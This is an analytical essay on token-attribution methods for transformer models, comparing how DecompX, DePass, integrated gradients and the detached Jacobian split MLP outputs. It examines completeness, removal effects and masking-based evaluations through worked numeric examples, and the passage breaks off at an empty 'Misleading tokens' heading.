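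A ReLU neuron with inputs +3 and −1 outputs 2. Separately, the inputs would give 3 and 0, which add up to 3, so their interaction accounts for −1. Completeness requires only that the shares add up to 2, so shares of 3 and −1, 2 and 0, or 1 and 1 all satisfy it.

Ablation doesn't determine how to divide the output either. Removing the +3 lowers the output from 2 to 0, and removing the −1 raises it from 2 to 3. These effects, 2 and −1, add up to 1 instead of 2. Any complete division must therefore give at least one input a share that differs from its removal effect, and the rules vary in which inputs they do this for.

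### DecompX's line through the origin

Modarressi and colleagues replace the curve $g$ with a straight line from the origin through the point $(z, g(z))$. The line's slope is the neuron's output divided by its input, and every component gets its own input times that slope:

$$\text{share}_m=\frac{g(z)}{z}\,p_m .$$

In the example the slope is 2/2 = 1, so the shares are 3 and −1. Modarressi and colleagues use one slope for all components because this guarantees that the shares add up to the neuron's output. They note that a separate slope for each component might follow the curve more closely, but think this would need a more thorough justification.

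The rule assumes that $g$ passes through the origin and never decreases. Both assumptions hold for ReLU. When a ReLU neuron is active, the line coincides with the function, so the shares also predict small changes exactly. BERT uses GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU that dips slightly below zero for negative inputs, to a minimum of about −0.17. Modarressi and colleagues ignore the dip because the values there are small.

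Because of the dip, the rule can still get the sign of a change wrong. At a pre-activation of −1, GELU's output is −0.159 and the line's slope is +0.159. The rule therefore implies that raising the pre-activation by 0.1 would raise the output by 0.016, but it actually lowers the output by 0.007. For positive pre-activations, the slope has the right sign but is too small. At a pre-activation of 1, it is 0.84, while the true rate of change is 1.08.

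Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, approached the same problem with integrated gradients, a general attribution method. It starts from a baseline, here all inputs at zero, raises every input in proportion to its final value, and adds up each input's effect along the way. They chose it because it guarantees completeness. They describe DecompX's treatment of the nonlinearity as a coarse linear approximation and their own as free of approximation. For a function of a sum, however, the integral has a simple solution:

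$$p_m\int_0^1 g'(\alpha z)\,d\alpha = p_m\,\frac{g(z)-g(0)}{z}=\frac{g(z)}{z}\,p_m ,$$

where the last step uses $g(0)=0$. This is DecompX's rule. At a single neuron the two methods differ only in how they treat biases, which Kobayashi and colleagues keep as a separate contributor and DecompX divides among the tokens.

Kobayashi and colleagues computed the integral numerically, and they expected their method to need a lot of computation for models with billions of parameters. Because of the equivalence, one division per neuron gives the same result. The equivalence also means that the slope rule describes what happens when all inputs grow from zero together in fixed proportions, not what happens when one input is removed and the others stay.

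The equivalence does not hold for gated MLPs, which the Llama models use. A gated neuron computes $g(p)\,q$, where $p$ and $q$ are two different weighted sums of its input. Suppose that $g$ is a ReLU, that component A supplies all of $p=2$, and that component B supplies all of $q=3$, so the output is 6. If we freeze the gate $g(p)$ and divide only $q$, B gets 6 and A gets nothing, just as freezing an attention pattern gives nothing to the components that determined it. Integrated gradients give each component 3. Removing either one lowers the output by 6.

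### DePass's softmax shares

Hong and colleagues keep the neuron's output at its recorded value and divide it in proportion to the exponential of each component's alignment with the neuron:

$$\text{share}_m=g(z)\,\frac{e^{p_m}}{\sum_{m'}e^{p_{m'}}} .$$

DecompX's rule can also be written as giving each input a fraction of the output, $p_m/z$. That fraction can be negative or larger than 1, while a softmax fraction always lies between 0 and 1. With inputs of +3 and −1, the softmax fractions are 0.982 and 0.018, which give output shares of 1.96 and 0.04.

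| Input | Slope rule | Softmax rule | Drop when removed | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | 3 | 1.96 | 2 | 2.5 |
| −1 | −1 | 0.04 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Sum | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The softmax rule comes very close to the removal effect of the first input but gets the sign of the second one wrong. Every component's share has the same sign as the neuron's output, so an input that suppresses the neuron receives a small positive credit. Conversely, if the neuron lowers the right answer's logit, a component that suppresses the neuron helps the answer, but the rule gives it a slightly negative score. Under DePass, a token can still receive a negative score by activating neurons that lower the answer's logit or through what attention heads copy, but never for suppressing a neuron that raises that logit.

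The softmax rule's shares also depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. If we multiply a ReLU neuron's input weights by 10 and divide its output vector by 10, the network computes the same function. The slope rule still credits the two inputs with 3 and −1, measured by their effect on the stream, but the softmax rule's shares change from 1.96 and 0.04 to 2.00 and 0.00. If we instead divide the input weights by 10 and multiply the output vector by 10, the softmax shares become 1.20 and 0.80. The formula that Hong and colleagues print computes the alignment from each component before normalization, although the neuron receives the normalized vector. Taken literally, the formula would make the division sharper in layers where the residual stream has a larger norm, regardless of what the neurons there do.

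An absent component also receives a share, since $e^0=1$. If a third component with no effect on the neuron joins the +3 and −1, it receives 0.09, more than twice the share of the −1. These shares add up in a long prompt. With 98 components at zero, the +3 receives only 0.34 of the neuron's output of 2, and the absent components together receive 1.65.

In a generative model, this matters most obviously for later tokens, whose components remain exactly zero at every earlier position because no position can attend to what follows it. Under the formula as written, later tokens would receive credit at the first MLP for a vector they could not have influenced. An implementation can prevent this by leaving zero components out of the softmax. The MLP rule is a setting in the released code, TsinghuaC3I's *DePass Attribution Toolkit*. The quick-start example sets it to softmax, and the README contains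 nothing about masking.

A worked example by Hong and colleagues suggests that later tokens were excluded in some way. They traced a feature for climate change in Llama-3.1-8B at the word "climate", the sixth token of a passage that continues for about two dozen more. The feature's activation was 35.25. "Climate" itself contributed 26.88, and the five tokens before it contributed between 1.48 and 3.08 each. These six scores add up to 36.3, and the total would have been far higher if each later token had received a comparable amount.

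Masking does not help with earlier tokens whose components are close to zero, since they still receive nearly as much as an absent one would without masking. In the same example, the words "the", "relationship" and "between" got identical scores of 1.4844, as we would expect if most of each score were a minimum that the softmax gives to every token.

A clearer example comes from Hong and colleagues, who scored the prompt "Catalonia belongs to the continent of" twice. As separate components, "Catal" and "onia" scored 6.16 and 1.27, or 7.43 together. As one component, the whole word scored 6.38, and each of the other five words gained between 0.17 and 0.23. Once attention patterns and normalization scales are frozen, every step of DePass is linear except the division at the MLPs, so under the slope rule the word's score would have been exactly the sum of its pieces' scores. The softmax rule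 instead gives higher scores to words that the tokenizer cuts into several pieces, because each piece gets its own minimum share. The difference was larger for the three-piece surname "Darrieux", which scored 6.05 as separate tokens and 4.12 as one word.

Hong and colleagues present the two versions as equally usable, and the important words do stand out in both. But a token's DePass score depends on how finely the analyst has divided everything else, even though the scores add up to the logit in each case.

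### Neurons that a component keeps silent

Both rules fail when one input completely suppresses the neuron's output. If the ReLU neuron receives inputs of +1 and −3, its pre-activation is −2 and its output is 0. DecompX assigns both inputs 0 because the slope is 0, and DePass does the same because its softmax fractions multiply an output of 0. Yet removing the −3 would raise the output to 1.

Suppose this neuron supports the label "positive" in a sentiment classifier, with "good" supplying the +1 and "not" supplying the −3. In "not good", the word "not" keeps evidence for the wrong label out of the residual stream. A decomposition doesn't show this effect at the neuron. The neuron as a whole also contributes zero, so splitting by neurons instead of tokens doesn't show it either.

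At a pre-activation of −2, GELU outputs −0.05, and the slope rule gives the −3 input a small but nonzero share of −0.07. Removing that input would raise the output by 0.89, about thirteen times the magnitude of its share. The softmax rule assigns nearly all of the −0.05 to the +1 input, which raises the pre-activation.

Small perturbations don't reveal the omission. Changing the −3 to −2.9 leaves a ReLU neuron at zero, as a share of zero implies. Only a change large enough to bring the pre-activation above zero reveals the input's effect. Integrated gradients also miss this effect, because increasing both inputs proportionally from zero lowers the pre-activation steadily from 0 to −2, so the neuron never turns on.

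Shapley values do reflect the suppression. If the +1 comes first, the neuron turns on, and the −3 then turns it off. If the −3 comes first, the output stays at zero throughout. Averaging over the two orders gives the +1 a credit of 0.5 and the −3 a credit of −0.5, which sum to the output of zero. So the blind spot comes from the particular rules, not from the completeness requirement.

Computing an exact Shapley value is slow because it requires the neuron's output for every subset of its inputs, and each additional input doubles the number of subsets. When Kobayashi and colleagues tried the Shapley methods on BERT-tiny, the smallest BERT, a 15-token input took more than 15 minutes. Integrated gradients took less than a second. On ten short sentences, the two approaches agreed on how much each part of a layer changed the overall pattern of contributions between tokens. That comparison covers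 whole layers, so it could easily hide disagreements about individual suppressed neurons.

### How much the MLP changes the attribution

An MLP moves no information between positions, but the vector it receives at each position is already a mixture of tokens, so it can change how much each token contributes there. Kobayashi and colleagues found that, for the sentence "Tokyo is the capital of ___", the MLP in BERT's last layer strengthened the contribution of "Tokyo" to the vector at the blank.

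To measure the effect in general, they computed one table of contributions between tokens before each MLP and another after it, using the length of each component vector as its contribution. They defined the change as 1 minus the rank correlation between the two tables. The change averaged 0.21 across layers in BERT-base and 0.15 in GPT-2.

Adding the residual connection then restored much of the earlier pattern, because in most layers the vector that bypassed the MLP was more than twice as long as the MLP's output. LayerNorm further reduced the MLP's effect on the pattern by shrinking a few dimensions in which the MLP's output was exceptionally large. When Kobayashi and colleagues left out the 1% of dimensions that LayerNorm scales down most, the change due to the MLP fell to 0.09 in BERT and 0.02 in GPT-2. A measure based on length gives such dimensions a lot of weight, so it may exaggerate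 how much an MLP rearranges credit that later layers can use.

The final scores provide a more direct test. When Modarressi and colleagues removed the MLP step from DecompX, masking reduced the predicted class's probability by a smaller average amount on most of their datasets.

| Dataset | Task | DecompX | Without the MLP step |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Sentiment | 0.627 | 0.494 |
| MNLI | Entailment between two sentences | 0.703 | 0.601 |
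| HateXplain | Hate speech | 0.612 | 0.546 |
| QNLI | Whether a sentence answers a question | 0.453 | 0.452 |

On QNLI, the MLP step made no difference to this measure, and DecompX did slightly better without it on a second measure, the classifier's accuracy after masking. Adding an MLP step to the older GlobEnc also helped, but less, with the fall in probability on SST-2 growing from 0.307 to 0.326. These results show that including the MLP usually improves the ranking of tokens. They provide little evidence on whether the slope rule is the right way to include it, because they only compare that rule with leaving the MLP out.

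### Why a rule with wrong signs can win a ranking test

Hong and colleagues describe the softmax rule as heuristic in origin and compared it with two other ways of normalizing the alignment scores, called linear-norm and linear-weighted. They tested all three on Llama-2-7B-chat, using factual prompts from the Known_1000 dataset. When they masked the 10% of tokens that each version of DePass ranked highest, the right answer's probability fell by 80.8% of its original value for softmax, 64.8% for linear-norm and 59.4% for linear-weighted.

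The softmax rule performs clearly better, even though it cannot give a suppressing input the right sign. The arithmetic of a ReLU neuron may explain why. Removing a positive input from an active neuron lowers the output by the size of that input or by the whole output, whichever is smaller, so the drop never exceeds the original output. Softmax shares stay within this limit, but slope shares can exceed it.

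Suppose there are three tokens, A, B and C, and two neurons that each raise the right answer's logit. The first neuron gets +10 from token A and −9 from token B, so its output is 1. The second gets +3 from token C and nothing from the others, so its output is 3.

| Token | Slope rule | Softmax rule | Drop in logit when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1.1 | 1 |
| B | −9 | 0.1 | −9 |
| C | 3 | 2.7 | 3 |

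The slope rule ranks A far above C, although removing A lowers the answer's logit only a third as much as removing C does. The softmax rule correctly ranks C first. It is badly wrong about B, whose removal would raise the logit by 9, but a test that masks the highest-ranked tokens never masks B. In a deep network, large slope shares of opposite sign can also pass through later layers, where they no longer cancel if a head or neuron responds to only one of them.

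The softmax rule's other flaws have little effect on such a test. It gives every token about the same minimum share, which hardly changes their order. The prompts are also short. In a ten-token prompt, masking 10% means masking one token, so the result depends mostly on how often a rule ranks the decisive token first. A rule can rank "Audible" first in "Audible.com is owned by" even if all its other scores are inaccurate.

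This explanation comes from small examples, and nobody has shown that it accounts for the 16-point gap between softmax and linear-norm. It does suggest a clearer way to distinguish the rules, which is to mask the tokens each rule scores lowest and check whether the answer becomes more likely. In the example with A, B and C, both rules rank B last, but only the slope rule's score implies that removing B would make the answer more likely.

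## What an exact sum does and does not show

The slope rule and the softmax rule can assign scores of opposite sign to the same input, yet under both rules the scores sum exactly to the model's logit. Hong and colleagues nonetheless treat the exact sum as a reason to trust the individual scores. They write that because DePass scores sum to the logit, they allow "direct interpretation of each score's impact on the prediction".

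One DePass example uses the prompt "The capital of France is" with the answer "Paris". DePass gave 8.94 to "capital", 5.06 to "France", 1.20 each to "The" and "is", 1.02 to "of", and −0.30 to the start-of-text marker. These scores add up to 17.12, the logit of "Paris". The total would be the same if "France" and the start-of-text marker swapped scores.

### Any shares that sum to one will pass

The same freedom exists at every layer. Suppose that the components at each position sum to the residual stream when they enter a layer. With frozen attention patterns and normalization scales, the attention block is linear, so the sum survives it. At the MLP, let component $m$ receive a fraction $\alpha_{m,k}$ of the output of neuron $k$. Together the components then gain

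$$\sum_m\sum_k \alpha_{m,k}\,g(z_k)\,v_k=\sum_k g(z_k)\,v_k\sum_m\alpha_{m,k}=\sum_k g(z_k)\,v_k ,$$

which is exactly what the MLP adds to the stream. The components therefore also sum to the residual stream at the next layer, and by repetition at every later one. The only property of the fractions that this proof uses is that they sum to one for each neuron. DePass computes them with a softmax, but a random number generator would do equally well, provided that one divides its numbers by their total.

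Checking that the components sum to the right vector constrains them very little. In a model whose vectors have 3,072 entries, a decomposition over ten tokens assigns 30,720 numbers at each position, but the check supplies only 3,072 equations. Nine of the ten component vectors can take any values, as long as the tenth makes up the difference.

Completeness is therefore a property of a method's design, and no experiment on a model can provide evidence for or against it. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the completeness of integrated gradients "a theorem about the method". Hong and colleagues compared three ways of normalizing the fractions. All three give exact sums, but they performed very differently under masking.

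*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* states this limitation openly. It introduced layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique that passes a classifier's output back from layer to layer while keeping the total constant. The paper defines the technique by a set of sum constraints. Any solution that satisfies them qualifies, and experiments must establish whether a particular solution is meaningful.

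Checking that the contributions sum to the logit ensures that no part of the output is missing. GlobEnc left out the MLP's own output, so a token that acted mainly through the MLPs could lose most of its credit with no sign of this in the scores. In a decomposition meant to be complete, such an omission would appear as a gap between the total and the logit. The same gap exposes many programming errors, such as a forgotten bias, a normalization scale from the wrong layer or a transposed matrix.

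Checking the sum does not catch errors that move credit between components without changing the total. The sum would still be exact if a program attached the scores to the wrong tokens, or if DePass's softmax gave credit to later tokens.

### The detached Jacobian

*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) contains the most precise sums in this literature. For a given prompt, Golden computes one matrix per token. Multiplying each token's initial vector by its matrix and adding the results gives the model's output embedding, the final vector from which the model computes the logits.

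The construction starts from the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each output entry with respect to each input entry. Multiplying the Jacobian by the input returns the output if scaling the input by any positive factor scales the output by the same factor, as in a ReLU network without biases. Researchers had already used this method to study image-denoising networks of that kind. Normalization, softmax and the smooth nonlinearities of current language models break the condition. When Golden multiplied the ordinary Jacobian of these models by the input, the result was far from the true output.

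He therefore writes each operation in the form $A(x)\,x$, a matrix that depends on the input times the input itself, and freezes $A(x)$. In practice this takes a few changes to the code. Deep-learning software computes derivatives automatically, and its "detach" command makes it treat a chosen quantity as a constant. Golden detaches the normalization scale, the attention pattern and the nonlinear factor in each MLP. The model's output stays the same, but its derivatives change, and the new derivatives form what he calls the detached Jacobian, $J^{+}$. If $x^*_i$ is the initial vector of token $i$ in the prompt and $y^*$ the output embedding, then

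$$y^*=\sum_i J^{+}_i(x^*)\,x^*_i .$$

Each term of this sum is a token's component of the output embedding, so its product with $u_y$ is that token's share of the logit. The detached Jacobian is thus another frozen decomposition, written as matrices instead of vectors. It requires a model without biases, and many current open models have none.

An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, reported a relative error of about $10^{-6}$ in 32-bit arithmetic and about $10^{-3}$ in 16-bit arithmetic for the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the". It defined relative error as the standard deviation of the error divided by that of the output embedding. The published version used 64-bit arithmetic and brought the error below $10^{-13}$. Golden tested models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families and gave further demonstrations on Phi 4, Ministral, OLMo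 2 and a distilled DeepSeek model. The largest model in the earlier version was a compressed Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters.

The error shrinks with more precise arithmetic, which shows that it is rounding error. Apart from rounding, the sum must be exact, because with everything frozen the network is a linear map that agrees with the model at $x^*$, and the derivative of a linear map is the map itself. An untrained network with random weights would give an equally exact sum. The tiny error confirms that Golden detached the right quantities in each model, but it is not evidence about how the model arrived at its prediction.

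Nor does the exact sum single out these matrices. For any model and any prompt, choose one token, say the third, and set

$$J_3=\frac{y^*\,(x^*_3)^{\top}}{x^*_3\cdot x^*_3},$$

with every other matrix equal to zero. Multiplying $J_3$ by $x^*_3$ returns $y^*$ exactly. This set of matrices credits the third token with the entire output, and it reproduces the output embedding as well as the detached Jacobian does.

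Golden concludes that language models, although nonlinear overall, can be interpreted through equivalent linear systems, and that they work in "extremely low-dimensional subspaces". He bases the second claim on the finding that a few directions account for nearly all of each matrix. He measures this by the stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest of them, which equals 1 when a matrix has a single direction. Over 100 short phrases, the first token's matrix had an average stable rank of 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B and 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B. The leading directions often correspond to sensible words, such as "bridge" and "highway" for the prompt about Marin. These findings describe the frozen network, and the exact sum does not show that they hold for the model. For example, the arbitrary $J_3$ above has a stable rank of exactly 1 regardless of what the model does.

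A steering experiment goes further by applying the matrices to a prompt other than the one they came from. Golden computed the detached Jacobian at an intermediate layer for "The Golden Gate", applied it to the token vectors of a new prompt, and mixed the result into the new prompt's activations at that layer. Qwen 3 8B continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. When asked about a trip to Arizona, Llama 3.1 8B placed a "Bright Golden Gate Bridge" trail in the Grand Canyon. Golden takes these results as validation that the matrices capture actual semantic representations.

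They clearly contain a direction associated with the bridge. But these are pilot results, with one example for each of three models. A matrix with a single dominant direction also pushes almost any input along that direction, so an arbitrary matrix like $J_3$, built from the activations for "The Golden Gate", might steer the model in much the same way, and the published examples do not include that comparison.

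### Exact at one input

Golden states that the map holds only for the prompt at which he computed it. The earlier version called the models "locally linear", while the later one uses "pointwise linear", which is more accurate because the map fails even very close to the input.

The activation function SiLU, which Golden calls Swish, shows why. It multiplies its input by a sigmoid: $g(x)=x/(1+e^{-x})$. At $x=2$, the sigmoid is 0.881 and the output is 1.762. Freezing the sigmoid gives the line $0.881x$, which is also DecompX's line through the origin. The true derivative at 2 is 1.091, because the sigmoid itself rises with $x$. The tangent at $x=2$ has this slope, and both lines meet the curve at that point.

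| Input | SiLU | Frozen line | Tangent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 1.871 | 1.850 | 1.871 |
| 2 | 1.762 | 1.762 | 1.762 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0.671 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.420 |

Both lines are exact at 2. Only the tangent is right for a small change from 2, and it is still closer than the frozen line halfway to zero. The frozen line is exact again at zero, which makes its shares complete. Shares computed from the tangent would sum to 2 × 1.091 = 2.182 instead of 1.762.

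The frozen line's accuracy at zero helps only if one removes the entire input. Suppose two components each supply 1 of the input of 2. The frozen line gives each 0.881, but removing one reduces the input to 1 and the output to 0.731, a drop of 1.031. The gap can be wider in Llama's gated MLPs, because Golden freezes the whole gate and the frozen map doesn't account for any change in the gate's input.

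Golden replies that validity in a neighbourhood matters less for language models, since their inputs are always vectors of actual tokens, never points in between. This is true of the inputs, but people usually read an attribution to learn what would happen if the prompt contained a different word. Replacing a word moves the input to another token's vector, where the map is again not guaranteed to be accurate. The vectors inside the model are also not restricted to a fixed list, and perturbation tests of attribution graphs change them by arbitrary amounts.

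### An impossibility theorem

The SiLU example concerns one function at one point, but *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in *PNAS* in 2024) proves that for any complete and linear attribution method, there are models for which its scores are no better than random guessing as a guide to the model's behaviour. The theorem covers integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values.

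It has three conditions. The attribution method must be complete, which here means that its attributions sum to the model's output minus the model's average output over a set of baseline inputs. The method must also be linear, which for this argument means that if a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone. Finally, the class of possible models must be moderately rich, a condition that neural networks easily satisfy.

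For a model with one feature, completeness forces the attribution to equal $f(x)$ minus the baseline average. A rich class of functions contains two that have the same value at $x$ and the same baseline average, although one rises at $x$ and the other falls, because they can differ elsewhere to make the averages match. Both get the same attribution, so the attribution can't show which one the model computes. Any rule for guessing "rising" from the attribution will be right about the first function exactly as often as it is wrong about the second. Linearity extends the problem to models with many features. The ordinary gradient, which is not complete, distinguishes the two functions.

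Hong and colleagues cite this theorem only as a theoretical challenge to gradient-based methods. As stated, the theorem mostly does not cover DePass and DecompX, even though one of its conditions is the completeness that Hong and colleagues advertise.

The first mismatch is that the shares in a frozen decomposition sum to the output itself, whereas the theorem assumes they sum to its difference from the output on a reference input. *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (2023) distinguishes these two kinds of completeness. They coincide for a model without biases, such as Llama, if the reference is a prompt whose token vectors are all zero, because every block then outputs zero and so does every logit. This does not hold for BERT, which has biases.

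A second mismatch is that the theorem assumes an attribution depends only on the function a model computes, whereas frozen attributions also depend on how the network computes it. In a gated neuron, for example, all the credit goes to whichever factor is not frozen. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) raises this objection to DeepLIFT, which also modifies a network according to its activation functions, and adds that it is unclear how such modifications relate to the original model's behaviour.

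DePass also fails the linearity condition, because its softmax gives a neuron's absent inputs a share of the output. The slope rule does not have this problem.

None of these mismatches rescues the methods, because the one-feature argument works for them directly. Compare a single SiLU neuron with a pair of SiLU neurons that reads the same input $x$ and computes

$$h(x)=-0.192\,g(x)-8.808\,g(-x).$$

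At $x=2$ the pair also outputs 1.762. If $x$ comes entirely from one token, any complete method must give that token a share of 1.762 in both networks. But raising $x$ to 2.1 raises the single neuron's output to 1.871 and lowers the pair's output to 1.659. Neither network has biases and there is only one input, so the example does not depend on a baseline or on how credit is divided among inputs. So a positive share does not even show that a slightly stronger input would raise the output.

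This is a worst case, and neither the theorem nor the example shows how often trained transformers behave this way. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) contrasts the theorem with its own impossibility results, which apply to extremely simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and argues that failure on simple functions is more surprising. It recommends scoring groups of features together, but that would not help a frozen decomposition under the slope rule, because a group's score there is just the sum of its members' scores.

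Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first deciding what one wants to know about the model. They found that, for a concretely defined question, running the model repeatedly can outperform many more complex attribution methods.

### The case for requiring completeness

Still, there are good reasons to insist on an exact sum. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (2019) calls completeness desirable because it makes a method "comprehensive in its accounting". If the scores cover only part of the output, the decisive influence may lie in the part they leave out, and a reader cannot tell how large that part is.

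Completeness also gives the scores a unit. A DePass score of 5.06 for "France" means 5.06 logits out of a total of 17.12, whereas multiplying all of a prompt's rollout scores by ten would not change what they are supposed to express. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) makes this argument, saying that completeness grounds the meaning of an attribution's magnitude and sign. The argument is sound for the unit, but completeness does not show that 5.06 is the right amount for "France".

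The best argument for requiring completeness is that it narrows the choice of method when combined with other requirements. The 2019 paper on Shapley values proves that only one method satisfies completeness together with four further axioms. Three of these require that a variable gets zero credit if the function does not depend on it, that variables with identical roles get equal credit, and that the attribution of a weighted sum of two networks is the same weighted sum of their attributions. On this view, the other axioms rule out random shares, so the fact that random shares pass the completeness check is no reason to drop it.

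Frozen decompositions, however, satisfy completeness while breaking several of the axioms that would narrow the choice. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which introduced integrated gradients, names sensitivity and implementation invariance, but not completeness, as fundamental axioms. Sensitivity requires a nonzero attribution for any feature that changes the prediction, but a component that affects the prediction only through the attention pattern gets zero when that pattern is frozen. Implementation invariance requires equal attributions for networks that compute the same function, which frozen attributions do not guarantee. DePass's softmax also breaks the axiom that irrelevant variables get zero credit.

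Some researchers would give up completeness instead. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) calls it overly restrictive, reports that enforcing it without a baseline leads to a contradiction, and keeps only linearity from the traditional axioms. For example, suppose a model outputs 5 for every prompt. Without a baseline, the tokens' shares must sum to 5, but each share should be zero because no token has any influence. DecompX has a small version of this problem because it divides BERT's biases among the tokens. Giving the biases a separate component would avoid it.

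## Tests that remove tokens or components

Completeness holds by construction, so evidence that a decomposition describes the model must come from experiments on the model. The most common experiment removes the tokens or components that an attribution ranks highest and reruns the model. If the ranking is right, the prediction should get worse. Most of the published evidence for DecompX and DePass comes from such tests.

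### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The experimenter first scores every token (or head, or neuron) and sorts them by score. The next step is to pick a percentage $K$ and remove either the top $K$% or everything except the top $K$%. The model then runs from the beginning on what remains, and the experimenter compares the probability of its original answer with the earlier value. If $x$ is the full prompt, $\hat y$ the answer and $r$ the set of top-ranked tokens, the two standard measures are

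$$\text{comprehensiveness}=p(\hat y\mid x)-p(\hat y\mid x\setminus r),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=p(\hat y\mid x)-p(\hat y\mid r).$$

Suppose a model gives "Amazon" a probability of 0.80. If removing "Audible" from the prompt lowers it to 0.10, comprehensiveness is 0.70. If keeping only "Audible" lowers it to 0.30, sufficiency is 0.50. Both numbers are drops in probability, so a good attribution has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Researchers usually repeat the measurement for several values of $K$ and average the results.

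Papers define the second measure, sufficiency, in different ways. Some report the probability retained instead of the probability lost, so higher is better. Hong and colleagues describe sufficiency as retained probability but say that lower is better, which is true only of the loss that their formula computes. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) instead tests sufficiency by removing the components ranked as unimportant and checking that this does little harm. This is much easier to pass than a test that keeps only the top 10% of heads, because removing the bottom 10% leaves 90% in place.

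Modarressi and colleagues object that removing one token at a time, though simpler, misses interactions. In "The movie was great and amusing", either adjective alone is enough for a positive prediction, so deleting just one may change nothing and make both look unimportant. Removing a group of tokens together avoids this problem but doesn't check their individual scores. If both adjectives are in the top group, scores of 5 and 5 produce the same result as scores of 9 and 1.

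### DecompX on text classifiers

Modarressi and colleagues tested DecompX on BERT-base and RoBERTa-base models fine-tuned for four classification tasks. They compared it with two rollout methods, GlobEnc and ALTI, and two gradient methods. They left out methods that estimate importance by repeatedly perturbing the input, such as LIME and SHAP, because earlier work had found them slow and unreliable. The table gives the average fall in BERT's probability for the predicted class when they masked the highest-ranked tokens, across all masking percentages.

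| Dataset | DecompX | ALTI | GlobEnc | Integrated gradients | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.627 | 0.416 | 0.307 | 0.340 | 0.310 |
| MNLI | 0.703 | 0.515 | 0.498 | 0.579 | 0.544 |
| QNLI | 0.453 | 0.355 | 0.342 | 0.381 | 0.366 |
| HateXplain | 0.612 | 0.469 | 0.401 | 0.445 | 0.433 |

DecompX also did best in the reverse test. On SST-2, the classifier's accuracy was 92.9% on full sentences. It fell by 2.6 points when the classifier saw only the 10% of tokens that DecompX ranked highest, compared with 7.3 points for the best of the other vector-based methods and 15.6 for the best gradient method.

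These margins are large, but the baselines were at a disadvantage because DecompX was the only method in the table with signed scores. GlobEnc and ALTI give only positive scores, and Modarressi and colleagues reduced each gradient vector to its length, which can't be negative. Consider the review "a dull plot but great acting", which a classifier labels positive. An unsigned method may rank "dull" near the top, and masking "dull" raises the probability of "positive", which counts against the method. DecompX can give "dull" a negative score and rank it last. When Modarressi and colleagues masked the lowest-ranked tokens on SST-2, the probability of the predicted class rose by an average of 0.001 with DecompX's ranking and fell by 0.040 with ALTI's.

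Getting signs right is a separate merit from tracking whole vectors accurately through the layers. A DecompX variant without the classifier helps to separate the two. It scores tokens by vector length, so its scores lose both their sign and their link to a particular class. On SST-2 this variant scored 0.288, below the 0.326 scored by GlobEnc with an MLP step added. On the other three datasets it scored higher than GlobEnc by 0.026 to 0.058. Tracking whole vectors therefore seems to help, but by much less than the headline gap suggests.

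### DePass on generative models

Hong and colleagues ran their token tests on the factual prompts of Known_1000 and on prompts for indirect object identification (IOI), where the model must complete a sentence such as "Tom and Amy went to the store. Tom handed a bag to" with the name that appeared only once. The baselines were three gradient methods and three methods that estimate importance from attention weights, including rollout. With Llama-2-13B, DePass outperformed the baselines on comprehensiveness on both sets, and they report the same for smaller Llama and Qwen models.

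Hong and colleagues suggest that the methods nearly tie on sufficiency in that model because almost any method keeps the few tokens that matter. They note that attention-based rankings did slightly better because those rankings preserve more of the sentence's structure. On Qwen2-7B, they report that DePass was ahead on both measures.

The results are good evidence that DePass ranks tokens better than gradients or attention weights do. None of the baselines was another vector decomposition, so the results don't show that DePass improves on DecompX, whose approach it extends, or on ALTI. A later method, Layer-wise Target Propagation, was compared directly with DePass.

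The formula for the score also has a flaw. Hong and colleagues measure the relative change in the right answer's probability,

$$\Delta p=\left|\frac{p(\hat y\mid x)-p(\hat y\mid \tilde x)}{p(\hat y\mid x)}\right|,$$

where $\tilde x$ is the shortened prompt. Because of the absolute value, a rise counts the same as a fall. If masking a token lifts the answer from 0.2 to 0.4, $\Delta p$ is 100%, exactly as if the probability had dropped to zero. A ranking could therefore earn credit for placing a harmful token first. This can only matter much on prompts where the model is unsure to begin with, since a probability above 0.5 can't double, and the published averages don't reveal how often it happened.

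#### Heads and neurons

Hong and colleagues tested scores for attention heads and MLP neurons on prompts that Llama-2-7B-chat answered correctly, taken from IOI and from CounterFact, a collection of factual questions. They ranked the heads and silenced some of them by setting their output weights to zero, then did the same for neurons by zeroing their activations. They compared DePass's rankings with rankings by the norm of each component's output and by activation times gradient. For neurons, they also used activation size as a baseline.

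Silencing the heads or neurons that DePass ranked highest lowered accuracy faster than silencing the other methods' highest-ranked ones. Silencing those that DePass ranked lowest reduced accuracy less than silencing the other methods' lowest-ranked ones. The same pattern appeared in smaller Llama and Qwen2 models.

This comparison omits an obvious competitor, which is to zero each neuron in turn and rank the neurons by how much the output changes. Hong and colleagues timed this procedure but did not report how well its ranking performs. For one layer of Llama-2-7B-chat, with 11,008 neurons, it took 321 seconds, against 7 for DePass. On two smaller models, DePass was 60 and 81 times faster. Because the test itself zeroes neurons, the slower ranking's score would have helped show how much accuracy DePass loses in exchange for speed.

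#### Misleading tokens

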